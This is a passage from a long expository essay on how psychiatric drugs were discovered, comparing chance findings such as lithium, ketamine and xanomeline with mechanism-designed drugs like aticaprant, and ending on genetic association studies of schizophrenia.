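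Even then, fluoxetine nearly failed. It showed little effect in its first trials, in people with psychosis or severe depression, and succeeded only in later studies of outpatients with milder depression. The FDA approved it in December 1987, and by 1993 doctors had prescribed it to 4.5 million Americans.

Paul puts the effect size of current antidepressants at about 0.3, which is modest. Effect size is the average difference between drug and placebo divided by the normal spread of patients' scores. The Lilly team reduced side effects, as they had set out to do, but did not make the drug any more effective.

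### Ketamine and the psychedelics

Ketamine and xanomeline became psychiatric treatments only after researchers had modern tools, and both act in ways that the 1950s drugs don't.

The chemist Calvin Lee Stevens made ketamine in 1962, and from 1970 doctors used it as an anaesthetic, including on soldiers in Vietnam. Sources give at least three accounts of how it became a treatment for depression. Paul and Potter say researchers who gave it to people with schizophrenia noticed that it lifted some patients' mood, although it generally made their psychosis worse. López-Muñoz and colleagues say someone noticed the improvement in people taking it as a street drug. In the American Psychiatric Association's article *Psychopharmacology May Be on Verge of New Era*, Gordon says researchers tried it because they suspected that glutamate, the brain chemical whose NMDA receptor ketamine blocks, was involved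 in depression. "We were a little bit lucky that it worked," he said. A year earlier, he had credited the discovery to chance observations by doctors.

These accounts can all be partly true. Hints that ketamine helped depression go back to the 1970s, but its reputation as a party drug discouraged clinical research for more than two decades. A theory about glutamate would have given researchers a respectable reason to look again. In 2000 a small trial found that depressed patients had improved three days after a low dose, whereas standard antidepressants take weeks. Esketamine, which reached the market in 2019, is one of the two mirror-image forms of the ketamine molecule.

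The theory may still be wrong. Alan Schatzberg, a psychiatrist at Stanford, pointed out in the same article that no other drug that blocks the NMDA receptor has the same effect, so ketamine must also be doing something else. If so, ketamine's history resembles lithium's, since in both cases a doubtful theory led researchers to test a drug that worked.

Psychedelics reached psychiatry by a similar route. The Swiss discovery of LSD's effects on the mind is one of the few that López-Muñoz and colleagues class as pure accident. Much later, researchers gave psychedelics to people dying of cancer to relieve their distress. Paul and Potter loosely call the antidepressant effect in these studies accidental, though relieving depression was one of the studies' aims. The studies were essentially open-label (everyone knew who was getting the drug), so hope and attention may explain some of the benefit.

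The results were promising enough to prompt several trials of psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, and of LSD in people with major depression. Placebo groups are less useful than usual in these trials because most people can tell whether they have taken a psychedelic. Other researchers are studying how the drugs work, hoping to make versions that relieve depression without the trip. As with imipramine, researchers began trying to explain and refine the drugs after someone saw patients improve.

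### Xanomeline

Xanomeline took about 30 years to get from a chance finding to an approved drug. Eli Lilly developed it in the early 1990s to improve thinking in people with Alzheimer's disease. It stimulates muscarinic receptors, which respond to the brain chemical acetylcholine. In a large phase 2 trial, it improved thinking only modestly. But about 30 percent of the patients had psychotic symptoms or disruptive behaviour, and the investigators noticed that these improved much more with xanomeline than with placebo.

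The trial's designers had not planned to measure that effect. Paul and Potter admit that the finding "would never pass rigorous statistical scrutiny", because researchers who look at enough outcomes will find some that improve by luck. But it was striking enough to justify a small placebo-controlled trial in schizophrenia, which also succeeded. Development then stopped because xanomeline made patients sick by stimulating muscarinic receptors in the gut as well as the brain.

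Pharmacologists got round this by pairing xanomeline with trospium, an older treatment for overactive bladder. Trospium blocks muscarinic receptors but carries a permanent electric charge that keeps it out of the brain, so it largely cancels xanomeline's effects in the rest of the body while xanomeline still acts in the brain. Karuna, the company that Paul ran, developed the combination as KarXT. The FDA approved it in 2024, making it the first approved schizophrenia drug that does not act directly on dopamine receptors. Bristol Myers Squibb, which bought Karuna, now sells it as Cobenfy.

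*Beyond dopamine*, a 2026 review, describes the two main phase 3 trials, EMERGENT-2 and EMERGENT-3. Each enrolled about 250 people who were in hospital because their schizophrenia had worsened. The trials lasted five weeks and measured symptoms on a standard scale called PANSS, on which lower scores mean milder symptoms.

| Trial | Average fall on the drug | Average fall on placebo | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Effect size |
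|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGENT-2 | 21.2 points | 11.6 points | 9.6 (5.2 to 13.9) | 0.61 |
| EMERGENT-3 | 20.6 points | 12.2 points | 8.4 (4.3 to 12.4) | 0.60 |

This is good evidence that the drug works over five weeks. A company analysis that pooled these two trials with an earlier one also found a significant benefit (Kaul, Sawchak and colleagues, 2024, *Efficacy of xanomeline and trospium chloride in schizophrenia*). But patients on placebo improved more than half as much as those on the drug. All three trials compared the drug only with placebo, so they can't show whether it works better than older antipsychotics.

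Between 14 and 21 percent of patients taking xanomeline-trospium had nausea, vomiting, constipation or indigestion, but the trials found no weight gain and none of the movement problems that older drugs cause. The patients were a fairly narrow group. The review *Xanomeline-Trospium* reports that in EMERGENT-2 about three-quarters were men, about three-quarters were Black, and every site was in the United States.

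Mansour, Hajjar and colleagues (2026) note in *Xanomeline–Trospium Validates Muscarinic Agonism as an Effective Non-Dopaminergic Treatment for Schizophrenia* that the drug is unsafe for people with moderate or severe liver or kidney disease. Everyone else has to take it on an empty stomach, which is hard for people who often struggle to keep taking medication.

The company has since returned to Alzheimer's disease, where the effect first appeared. In November 2026, the first open-label results from its phase 3 programme in Alzheimer's patients with psychosis showed fewer hallucinations and delusions and no new safety problems (Kuntz, 2026, *Clinical Data From Phase 3 ADEPT Studies Evaluating KarXT for Alzheimer Disease*). Without a placebo group, these results can't establish that the drug caused the improvement.

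Gordon also cited this drug as a product of basic neuroscience, which had suggested that muscarinic receptors might matter in psychosis. Paul and Potter credit the alert investigators at Lilly. Paul's account deserves more weight here, because a company executive has little to gain by saying his product began with a lucky accident. But the accident alone didn't produce a treatment, and patients waited more than 20 years for one. Developing it required knowing which receptors cause the sickness, where in the body they are, and which molecules can't enter the brain.

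Researchers also used those years to work out why xanomeline calms psychosis. One muscarinic receptor, M4, reduces dopamine signaling when activated, so the drug may work partly by acting indirectly on dopamine, the target of older antipsychotics. That work gave companies a reason to design more selective compounds, such as emraclidine. Mansour and colleagues add that people with schizophrenia appear to have fewer muscarinic receptors in several brain regions. If this shortage helps cause the illness, xanomeline may be treating something close to the cause, but researchers studied these receptors so closely partly because the drug had worked.

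### How much of this was luck

The table sets out the main cases.

| Drug | Original purpose | What someone noticed | When researchers understood the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | Dissolving uric acid for an experiment on urine | Guinea pigs became lethargic | Decades later, and only in part |
| Chlorpromazine | Protecting patients during surgery | Calm, then fewer hallucinations and delusions | From the 1960s |
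| Iproniazid | Treating tuberculosis | Patients' mood improved | 1950s |
| Imipramine | Replacing chlorpromazine | Three depressed patients recovered | 1960s |
| Chlordiazepoxide | Replacing meprobamate | Animals became calm and relaxed | Late 1970s |
| Clozapine | Finding more three-ring drugs | Less psychosis without stiffness or tremor | Its extra benefit is still unexplained |
| Fluoxetine | Improving on imipramine | Nothing unexpected | Before the first patient took it |
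| Ketamine | Anaesthesia | Mood improved | NMDA action known before the 2000 trial, but its effect on depression still disputed |
| Xanomeline | Improving thinking in Alzheimer's disease | Psychotic symptoms improved | Receptors known from the start, the link to psychosis worked out later |

Historians disagree about whether to call such discoveries serendipity. The psychiatrist Donald Klein wrote that all the major families of psychiatric drugs came from it, while Dilip Jeste and colleagues denied that it produced even the most important treatments. Members of the same team have disagreed about chlorpromazine. Jean Thuillier said the team found it by chance, but Deniker gave more credit to the chemists making new compounds.

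Part of the disagreement is over what "serendipity" means. Horace Walpole, who coined the word in the eighteenth century, used it for discoveries made by "accident and sagacity", so luck alone was not enough. López-Muñoz and colleagues try to settle the matter by asking whether the researcher was looking for the effect. By that test, pure accidents are rare. Their best example of one is valproate, a common industrial solvent. In 1963 a French researcher used it to dissolve compounds he was testing against seizures, and found that every mixture worked, regardless of which compound it contained. Doctors who gave a related compound to people with epilepsy then noticed that it also steadied their mood.

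More often, an accident started a deliberate search. Kuhn was looking for an antipsychotic when three patients unexpectedly recovered, and he then chose 37 more to test the finding. López-Muñoz and colleagues put lithium, chlorpromazine and clozapine in the same group. In other cases, researchers designed a drug for one purpose and found another by accident. In 1912 the German doctor Alfred Hauptmann, kept awake by his epileptic patients' seizures, gave them the sleeping drug phenobarbital and found that they had fewer seizures by day as well as by night. Ketamine belongs in this group and, by the same test, so does xanomeline.

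Haloperidol and fluoxetine are at the planned end of the scale. López-Muñoz and colleagues also put chlordiazepoxide there, because Sternbach wanted a tranquilliser and found one. That seems too strict a definition of serendipity, since he had been told to stop looking. They consider whether he wanted the effect, but not whether he had any reason to expect it from that compound.

Defenders of the discoverers rightly point out that preparation mattered. Kuhn accepted that luck had helped but said it was "not decisive", because he had to recognise an antidepressant while looking for something else. Cade had predecessors in the nineteenth-century doctors who believed that uric acid caused mental illness and used lithium to dissolve it. William Hammond in New York gave lithium bromide for mania in 1871, and the Danish doctor Carl Lange gave lithium for recurring depression in the 1880s. Their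 theory was false, but a range of lithium doses was known from their work. According to Fountoulakis, Cade based his first doses on that older tradition, although he later said he had just been lucky.

These histories come largely from the discoverers' own papers and memoirs. Scientists tend to present a surprise as the result of a plan, so these accounts probably understate the role of luck, although some discoverers may have exaggerated it because an accident makes a better story.

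For the argument about psychiatry, though, what the planners knew matters more than whether a discovery was planned. Janssen and the Lilly team planned carefully, but they relied on knowledge of drugs. Agomelatine, an antidepressant approved in Europe in 2009, came closer to starting from the illness. Its designers knew that depressed people often have disturbed daily rhythms, so they looked for a compound that acts like melatonin, the hormone that helps set the body clock. It worked in trials, but its makers gave up on the US market in 2011, and no similar drug has followed. As late as 2007, *The ethics of clinical innovation in psychopharmacology* stated that every new class of psychiatric drug had begun with a doctor's observation or experiment. Brexanolone, approved in 2019, is the clearest exception since.

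Klein blamed psychiatry's lack of new drugs partly on a loss of serendipity, and wanted institutions that would make lucky observations more likely. López-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that such observations may be rarer because companies now design drugs around chosen targets, researchers spend less time with patients, and everyone relies on placebo-controlled trials with outcomes fixed in advance. Xanomeline is evidence against the last reason, because investigators noticed its effect on psychosis in that kind of trial, when they paid attention to symptoms they had not set out to treat.

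## Trials of drugs designed from a brain mechanism

If a drug designed from a brain mechanism helps patients, then understanding the brain has led to a treatment, which is what the new tools were meant to make possible. Companies have tried to make such drugs many times since the 1990s, usually without success. The failure of aticaprant, a drug for depression, is especially informative because researchers had shown that it reached its target and changed the brain activity they wanted to change.

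### The reasons for blocking the kappa receptor

Aticaprant's developers focused on anhedonia, the loss of interest and pleasure that many depressed people have and that often persists after other symptoms improve. They thought an overactive response to stress might cause it.

Under stress, some brain cells release dynorphin, one of the body's own opioids. Other natural opioids help make rewards enjoyable, but dynorphin acts on the kappa opioid receptor. In animals, this causes distress and reduces dopamine signalling in the reward circuit, which includes the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that becomes active when a person expects something good. A drug that blocked the kappa receptor should stop dynorphin from affecting the circuit this way and restore some interest and pleasure.

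*Will the promise of translational neuropsychopharmacology research ever deliver?* (McGinty, Arango and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to rodent experiments more than 20 years earlier. Testing it in people took so long partly because nobody had a suitable drug. According to *Novel medications for problematic alcohol use*, the standard laboratory compound kept having effects after it had left the receptor. So did JDTic, a compound researchers hoped to give to patients, which was also bad for the heart.

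Eli Lilly made aticaprant, which avoided these problems. Researchers used positron emission tomography (PET), in which a radioactive tracer shows how much of a receptor a drug occupies, and found that 10 milligrams a day saturated the brain's kappa receptors when the drug was at its peak level. Many earlier psychiatric drugs had gone into large trials without any such evidence that they acted on their targets.

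### The fast-fail trial

NIMH paid for the next step under a scheme it called "fast-fail". A small trial would test whether a drug changed the relevant brain circuit in patients, so that developers could drop a drug that didn't before spending heavily on it. In *A randomized proof-of-mechanism trial*, Krystal, Pizzagalli and colleagues argued that this would allow smaller phase 2 trials that predicted phase 3 results more reliably.

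Their trial, published in 2020, enrolled people who had anhedonia and either a mood or an anxiety disorder, so they chose patients by symptom more than by diagnosis. For eight weeks, 45 people took aticaprant and 44 took placebo. The main outcome was activity in the ventral striatum, which the researchers measured with fMRI while participants played a game in which a signal meant they could win money. Activity was higher in the aticaprant group, with a moderate effect size of 0.58.

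The effect on symptoms was less clear. Anhedonia scores improved more on aticaprant than on placebo, but *Pharmacological Monotherapy for Depressive Disorders*, a 2025 review, notes that overall depression and anxiety scores showed no such advantage. *Emerging Medications for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, another 2025 review, calls the benefit for anhedonia unclear. The trial was designed to test the mechanism, and with 89 people it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

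By that standard it succeeded. Paul and Potter called the work on aticaprant one of psychiatry's best examples of using evidence from the brain to justify an expensive trial, though Potter was not a neutral judge because he was one of the fast-fail trial's authors. In April 2024, when the large trials were well under way, McGinty and colleagues also praised the work as an excellent example of how to fix a "leaky pipeline".

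### Aticaprant and navacaprant in large trials

After taking over aticaprant, Johnson & Johnson ran a phase 2 trial of the drug between 2018 and 2020. In the trial, 169 people who were still depressed on a standard antidepressant added either aticaprant or a placebo for six weeks (Schmidt, Kezic and colleagues, 2024, *Efficacy and safety of aticaprant, a kappa receptor antagonist*). The researchers scored depression on the MADRS, a 60-point scale on which higher scores mean worse symptoms.

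To reduce the problem of placebo response, the trial first gave everyone placebo for up to three weeks without telling them when the real comparison would begin. The main analysis left out anyone who had improved by 30 percent or more in that period. Among the 121 people who remained, scores fell 2.1 points more on aticaprant than on placebo, an effect size of 0.23. Excluding the placebo responders should have increased the difference, but it was larger in the analysis of all 166 patients with usable data, at 3.1 points and an effect size of 0.36.

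The company counted the main result as positive under a deliberately lenient rule, which gave the trial a one in five chance of passing even if aticaprant did nothing. This is defensible in phase 2, where a company wants to avoid throwing away a good drug. The main result would have missed the usual standard of statistical significance, though the analysis of all patients would have met it.

The most encouraging finding was that, as the theory predicted, the drug beat placebo by more among patients with worse anhedonia (5.1 points) than among the others (1.9 points). Johnson & Johnson built its phase 3 programme, VENTURA, around patients with moderate to severe anhedonia. The company forecast peak sales of $1 billion to $5 billion a year, according to Fierce Biotech's *J&J fails to ace Ventura, stopping phase 3 depression program*.

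Neumora, a smaller company, was testing a rival kappa blocker called navacaprant, which patients took without another antidepressant. Benefits for depression and anhedonia had also been reported from its phase 2 trial, according to HCPLive. The two companies reported five phase 3 trials in total. The table shows how far MADRS scores fell over six weeks. Small mismatches in the last column come from rounding.

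| Trial | Drug | Patients in main comparison | Fall on drug | Fall on placebo | Advantage of drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VENTURA-1 | Aticaprant | 313 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| VENTURA-2 | Aticaprant | 313 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| KOASTAL-1 | Navacaprant | 383 | 12.5 | 12.5 | None |
| KOASTAL-2 | Navacaprant | 430 | 12.2 | 12.0 | 0.3 |
| KOASTAL-3 | Navacaprant | 422 | 10.1 | 10.8 | −0.7 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The aticaprant figures come from the EU Clinical Trials Register's *Randomized, Double-blind, Multicenter, Parallel-group, Placebo-controlled Study* (2025) and its entry for the second trial. The VENTURA trials treated 951 people in all, but their main analyses covered only adults under 65 with marked anhedonia.

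Neumora's KOASTAL-1 trial was the first to fail, in January 2025. The company's head of research, Rob Lenz, said the results did not fit the body of evidence for the mechanism (Psychiatric Times, 2025). Neumora argued that the failure might be due to chance, because a phase 2 trial of aticaprant had been positive. That argument became weaker on 6 March, when Johnson & Johnson (2025) ended its depression programme for aticaprant because of "insufficient efficacy in the target patient population".

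By then Neumora had paused its other two trials, and it changed how they were run before resuming them. Neumora (2026) reported in June that both had failed. Among the 426 patients who joined after the changes, scores fell by 12.1 points on both navacaprant and placebo. Sagonowsky (2026), in *Neumora to lay off 35% of staff*, described the programme's record as "0 for 3". Neumora dropped the drug and cut about 35 percent of its staff.

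### What the failures mean

Researchers often learn very little from a failed psychiatric trial. The theory may be wrong, but the drug may also have failed to reach its target, or it may have helped a few patients whose improvement disappeared in the average. A large placebo response can also hide a real benefit. Paul and Potter complain that nobody knows whether many failed drugs ever had their intended effect in the brain. Without that evidence, a company can abandon a good theory or keep pursuing a bad one.

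The disappointing results of the kappa trials are harder to explain by saying the drug didn't act on its target. PET had shown that aticaprant reached the receptor, and the fast-fail trial had shown an effect on the reward circuit. In VENTURA-1, 12 percent of patients taking the drug had itching, compared with 2 percent on placebo, which is another small sign that it was active. Drugs that stimulate kappa receptors relieve itching, so a drug that blocks them might well cause it, although this could happen outside the brain.

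Placebo response is a better explanation for these results, since patients on placebo improved by 9 to 12 points. But the trials were large enough to limit how much benefit it could have masked. In VENTURA-1, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 3.2-point advantage for aticaprant to a 1.5-point disadvantage, and the second trial's interval was similar. These intervals leave room for a small benefit, but not for the 5.1-point difference seen in phase 2 among patients with worse anhedonia.

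The main outcome in the VENTURA trials was overall depression, so defenders of the theory might reply that the trials measured the wrong thing. *Research agenda to advance anhedonia assessment, understanding and treatment*, a 2026 report from a meeting of specialists, criticizes depression trials for often measuring anhedonia crudely and as a secondary outcome. Anhedonia was a secondary outcome in the VENTURA trials, but they measured it with a 17-question scale designed for it. On this scale, patients on aticaprant improved by 12.0 points in the first trial and 8.8 in the second, compared with 10.5 and 8.2 for patients on placebo.

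It is harder to rule out the possibility that the trials mixed patients with different underlying problems. Choosing people with anhedonia was an improvement on choosing everyone with depression, but doctors have no test for an overactive kappa system. If only one anhedonic patient in ten has one, the drug could work very well for those patients and still fail in a trial. Even then, it wouldn't help anyone until researchers could identify those patients.

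The simplest interpretation is that blocking the kappa receptor changes activity in the ventral striatum but does little for most people's depression. The scan measured the drug's effect on the brain well but was a poor predictor of whether patients would feel better. Fast-fail was designed to stop drugs that didn't affect the circuit, so it couldn't stop one that affected the circuit but did little for most patients. Johnson & Johnson is still developing the drug, and AdisInsight's *Aticaprant* records that it entered a phase 1 trial as an additional treatment for schizophrenia in March 2026.

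### Other designed candidates

The kappa blockers came after many failures. These are prominent examples, not a random sample, so we can't estimate a success rate from them.

| Candidate | Intended mechanism | Main trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aprepitant | Blocks the receptor for substance P, a brain chemical involved in stress, to treat depression | Five phase 3 trials | No better than placebo |
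| Pexacerfont | Blocks CRF1, a receptor that helps start the hormonal response to stress, to treat anxiety | One phase 2 trial, 260 patients | No better than placebo |
| Pomaglumetad | Activates mGlu2/3 receptors to reduce glutamate release in schizophrenia | One trial, about 1,000 patients | No better than placebo |
| Mavoglurant and basimglurant | Block the glutamate receptor mGluR5 to correct excess signalling in fragile X syndrome | Three phase 2 trials, 175, 139 and 183 patients | No better than placebo |
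| Ulotaront | Activates the receptor TAAR1 to treat schizophrenia | Two phase 3 trials, 435 and 464 patients | Both missed their main goal |
| Iclepertin | Raises glycine, which helps NMDA receptors work, to improve thinking in schizophrenia | Three phase 3 trials, about 1,800 patients in all | No improvement over placebo in thinking or daily functioning |
| Emraclidine | Boosts the muscarinic receptor M4 to treat schizophrenia | Two phase 2 trials, 379 and 373 patients | Both missed their main goal |

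Several of these drugs did well in an earlier trial. In 1998 Merck reported that aprepitant worked about as well as the antidepressant paroxetine. Pomaglumetad, ulotaront and iclepertin each beat placebo in phase 2. Somewhat weaker results are likely in later trials, because companies keep testing the drugs with the best early results, and the best results in small trials are partly luck.

Three of the failures are especially convincing because the trials included an established drug that worked. Paroxetine beat placebo in the aprepitant trials that included it, escitalopram did so in the pexacerfont trial, and risperidone did so in the large pomaglumetad trial. These trials could therefore detect an effective drug, and the new ones didn't work. The main ulotaront and emraclidine trials had no such comparison. In the first large ulotaront trial, patients on placebo improved by about 19 points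 on PANSS, the schizophrenia scale. That is as much improvement as many effective drugs achieve, so the trial is weak evidence about the theory.

Even a strong negative result can be disputed. Aprepitant failed as a treatment for depression, although it occupied nearly all of its receptors in PET studies. Researchers at GlaxoSmithKline later argued, based on mixed trial results for the related drug orvepitant, that a substance P blocker had to occupy virtually every receptor all day to relieve depression. Aprepitant did become a successful medicine for nausea after chemotherapy, so the chemists had made a good drug for the target but were wrong about its effect on depression.

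Drugs that worked in mice have failed in people even for fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability for which researchers know the single gene responsible. In mice without that gene, mGluR5 blockers correct many abnormalities, but two of these drugs, Novartis's mavoglurant and Roche's basimglurant, failed in teenagers and adults. One explanation was that treatment came too late, after the brain had developed. A later trial therefore gave mavoglurant to children under seven and combined it with language training, but it found no benefit either.

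Ulotaront doesn't really belong among drugs designed from a brain mechanism, although people often cite it as one. Its discoverers wanted an antipsychotic that did not act on dopamine receptors in the usual way, and they screened compounds by using computers to analyse how mice behaved. They worked out its likely target later. This approach is closer to the old method of testing compounds in rodents.

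Emraclidine is the most awkward case for the hope that understanding a lucky discovery better will produce a better drug. It acts on the M4 receptor more selectively than xanomeline, and Paul and Potter thought an early trial suggested that it too might relieve psychosis. AbbVie paid $8.7 billion for the company developing it, but both phase 2 trials failed in November 2024. Placebo response may have hidden some benefit, but xanomeline may also need its effects on other receptors to work. Companies are still pursuing M4, and Neumora is testing another drug that boosts it.

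Drugs designed from a mechanism can also reach the market without being better than existing drugs. Slate Star Codex's *The Vision Of Vilazodone And Vortioxetine*, an essay by a psychiatrist, describes two antidepressants of the early 2010s whose makers tried to improve on SSRIs. SSRIs raise serotonin at once but take weeks to relieve depression. One theory was that cells detect the extra serotonin through a receptor called 5-HT1A and release less serotonin until the receptors adapt. A drug that both blocked reuptake and acted on these receptors might therefore work sooner or better.

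Vilazodone and vortioxetine were both designed from a brain mechanism, and the FDA approved them. Approval showed that the drugs worked, but not that the reasoning behind them was right. The only direct comparison found between vilazodone and an SSRI did not show that vilazodone worked faster. Vortioxetine treated depression about as well as older drugs, with an effect size of about 0.2 against placebo. It also blocks a receptor that causes nausea, yet nausea is one of its common side effects.

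### Brexanolone and zuranolone

Brexanolone is the best example of basic neuroscience producing a psychiatric drug. In 1986 a team at the US National Institutes of Health, including Steven Paul, reported that certain by-products of steroid hormones strengthen the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical, at one of its receptors. One of these is allopregnanolone, which the body makes from progesterone. Allopregnanolone levels rise during pregnancy and drop sharply after birth.

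As Paul and Potter recount, Jamie Maguire and Istvan Mody later found that mice reduce their supply of these GABA receptors during pregnancy and have to restore it after giving birth. When the researchers removed one part of the receptor, mothers nested badly, neglected their pups and sometimes killed them. Steroids like allopregnanolone improved their behaviour. This suggested that some women become depressed after giving birth because their brains adjust badly to the sudden change, and that giving them allopregnanolone for a few days might help.

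Brexanolone is allopregnanolone in a form that doctors can give through a drip. Sage Therapeutics, a company Paul helped found, first gave it to a few women without a placebo group and then ran controlled trials. Zuranolone, a related synthetic compound, came next as a capsule that women take for 14 days. The table shows the main trials in depression after childbirth, which measured the change in score on the Hamilton scale (0 to 52) after 60 hours for brexanolone and on day 15 for zuranolone.

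| Trial | Women | Fall on drug | Fall on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brexanolone, severe depression | 138 | 19.5 (lower dose), 17.7 (higher dose) | 14.0 | 5.5 and 3.7 |
| Brexanolone, moderate depression | 108 | 14.6 | 12.1 | 2.5 |
| Zuranolone, 30 mg | About 150 | 17.8 | 13.6 | 4.2 |
| Zuranolone, 50 mg | 196 | 15.6 | 11.6 | 4.0 |

These benefits are worthwhile, and they came within days, which matters because a new mother with severe depression can't easily wait six weeks for an SSRI to work. But patients on placebo also had most of the improvement seen with brexanolone.

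The FDA approved brexanolone for depression after childbirth in 2019. Patients received it as a 60-hour infusion and needed medical supervision because some became extremely drowsy or lost consciousness. Its list price was $34,000. Few women took it, and its maker, Sage, stopped selling it at the end of 2024. Zuranolone, a capsule the FDA approved for the same condition in August 2023, has replaced it. The capsule carries a warning against driving for at least 12 hours after a dose.

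The FDA refused to approve zuranolone for major depression in general. One large trial for that use had failed, and in another the drug beat placebo by only 1.7 points on day 15. Its larger benefit in depression after childbirth fits the theory that a hormonal change is involved, although researchers have not consistently found lower allopregnanolone in the women who become depressed. These women may be sensitive to the change in the hormone rather than short of it.

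McGinty and colleagues credit both drugs to animal research done 20 to 30 years earlier. The first approval came 33 years after the 1986 discovery, and that drug was on the market for about five years. The research succeeded, but slowly, and it helped with a type of depression that has a clear starting point and an obvious biological event just before it. Researchers have that kind of clue for few psychiatric illnesses.

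### Orexin and sleep

Research on orexin moved much faster. Two teams independently discovered this brain chemical in 1998. Within about two years, researchers had found that dogs with inherited narcolepsy had a faulty orexin receptor, that mice without orexin had sudden sleep attacks, and that most people with narcolepsy and sudden muscle weakness had lost nearly all their orexin-producing brain cells. Orexin evidently helps keep animals and people awake.

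Research on orexin, a brain chemical that promotes wakefulness, suggested a new kind of sleeping pill that blocks orexin instead of sedating the whole brain. The FDA approved suvorexant in 2014, only 16 years after orexin's discovery, followed by lemborexant in 2019 and daridorexant in 2022. Their benefits are modest. In a trial of 930 people with insomnia, the higher dose of daridorexant reduced time awake during the night by about 18 minutes more than placebo after three months.

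Replacing the missing orexin signal in narcolepsy is closer to treating a cause. Orexin doesn't pass easily into the brain, so chemists needed a small molecule that would activate its receptor. Takeda's first oral candidate worked, but it injured some patients' livers, and the company stopped the trials in 2021. In a phase 2 trial of its successor, oveporexton, with 112 people, those taking the drug could stay awake in a quiet room for 12 to 25 minutes longer than before, depending on the dose, while those on placebo did slightly worse than before. Takeda reported in July 2025 that both phase 3 trials had succeeded.

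Whether this counts as a success for psychiatry is debatable, because its main diagnostic manual includes insomnia and narcolepsy, but neurologists and sleep specialists treat most people with narcolepsy. Orexin was an easier target because narcolepsy has three advantages that schizophrenia and depression lack: it involves the loss of one small group of cells, dogs and mice have recognisably the same problem, and a sleep laboratory can measure whether a drug works.

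### Why one good finding is seldom enough

A drug designed from a brain mechanism works only if a whole series of assumptions is true. For a drug like aticaprant, five of them are:

1. The circuit helps cause the symptom in people.
2. The target affects that circuit in people as it does in animals.
3. A safe dose of the drug acts on the target.
4. Correcting the circuit relieves the symptom in someone who is already ill.
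5. Enough patients in the trial have this particular fault for the benefit to show.

If each of the five assumptions has a 60 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the 60 percent only illustrates how a drug that depends on several reasonable assumptions can still be a bad bet.

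A large advance in one area may therefore achieve little. If researchers became certain about one of the five, the chance of success would rise only to 13 percent. Raising all five from 60 to 70 percent would increase it to 17 percent, and raising them to 80 percent would increase it to 33 percent.

PET and the fast-fail trial gave good evidence for the second and third assumptions, that aticaprant reaches its target and changes the circuit. Even if both had been certain, the drug's chance of success on these figures would have been 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent.

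A chance observation in patients avoids much of this problem. When investigators saw psychosis improve on xanomeline, they didn't need to know which circuit caused the psychosis or whether mice had the same one. They still needed controlled trials because the observation could have been a fluke, but if it was real, every step between taking the drug and improving had already worked in at least some patients.

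## Genetic studies and the search for drug targets

Aticaprant's developers could measure what the drug did to the reward circuit, but much of their evidence that the circuit causes anhedonia came from animals. Genetics gives more direct evidence about causes in people. An unusual brain scan might result from schizophrenia or from years on medication, whereas inherited DNA comes before both. Genetic differences also account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in risk for schizophrenia and for bipolar disorder, so genetic studies have plenty to find.

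For years researchers picked candidate genes on theoretical grounds and tested them in small groups of patients. Most of those candidates were probably wrong. Domenici (2017) noted in *Schizophrenia genetics comes to translation* that few of them appeared in the first long list of results from large studies.

### How an association study works

A genome-wide association study compares patients with healthy people at millions of places where DNA commonly differs, so it doesn't need a theory of the illness. *Mapping genomic loci implicates genes and synaptic biology in schizophrenia* (Trubetskoy, Pardiñas and colleagues, 2022) tested about 7.6 million variants. At the usual one-in-20 standard of significance, chance alone would have made hundreds of thousands of them look like discoveries. Geneticists therefore accept only results that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tests.

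The studies have to be so large because the effects are small and the threshold is strict. Suppose 30 percent of the relevant chromosomes in healthy people carry a variant, and each copy multiplies the odds of illness by 1.05. In patients, the figure will be about 31 percent. In a study of 1,000 patients and 1,000 healthy people, chance alone typically shifts the comparison by about 1.5 percentage points, so researchers couldn't distinguish a real difference of one point from chance. They would need roughly 59,000 patients, and as many healthy people, for a 50 percent chance of passing the threshold.

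A positive result identifies a stretch of DNA, called a locus, rather than a gene. People inherit neighbouring variants together in blocks, so dozens of variants may show the same association even if only one of them has any effect.

### The growing list

In 2008 a study of 479 patients and 2,937 healthy people found a signal near the gene ZNF804A. According to *Mood Stabilizers in Psychiatric Disorders*, a study the next year named six genes from a sample of 64 patients and 74 healthy people. That sample was far too small to detect effects of the size now known. Researchers then began pooling samples. A consortium reported five new loci in 2011, and Hyman put the total at about 75 by the end of 2012. In 2014 the count reached 108, based on 36,989 patients (*Genetic Variants from Large Cohorts and Familial Studies Implicate Common Mechanisms*).

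Trubetskoy and colleagues raised the number of genomic regions linked to schizophrenia to 287 by comparing 76,755 patients with 243,649 healthy people. *Biological insights into schizophrenia from ancestrally diverse populations* (2026) added more than 100 by using the health records and DNA of US veterans, including many of African ancestry, a group earlier studies had largely left out. The total is now about 400.

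Genetic studies of other disorders have followed the same pattern. *Genomics yields biological and phenotypic insights into bipolar disorder* (2025) reports 298 loci from 158,036 patients, four times as many loci as before. The Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, the collaboration behind much of this work, reported 635 loci for depression in 2025 from about 689,000 patients.

These findings have lasted, unlike the old candidate genes. The 108 loci of 2014 contained 128 separate associations, and Trubetskoy and colleagues found that all but one were still supported eight years later. The test was not fully independent, because the later study included many of the same patients. But it had about twice as many patients, and chance associations should have weakened as new patients were added.

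### Small effects and rare mutations

An odds ratio of 1.05 is typical of these variants, and it changes any one person's risk very little. If someone's lifetime risk of schizophrenia were 1 percent, such a variant would raise it to about 1.05 percent. That is about one extra case among every 2,000 people with the variant.

Together, however, common variants explain about 24 percent of the variation in liability to schizophrenia, though the loci that pass the strict threshold explain only 2.4 percent. Researchers can combine a person's variants into a polygenic score. People in the top 1 percent of scores have 5.6 times everyone else's odds of schizophrenia. If the average risk is 1 percent, theirs is about 5 percent, so about 95 in 100 would never develop the illness.

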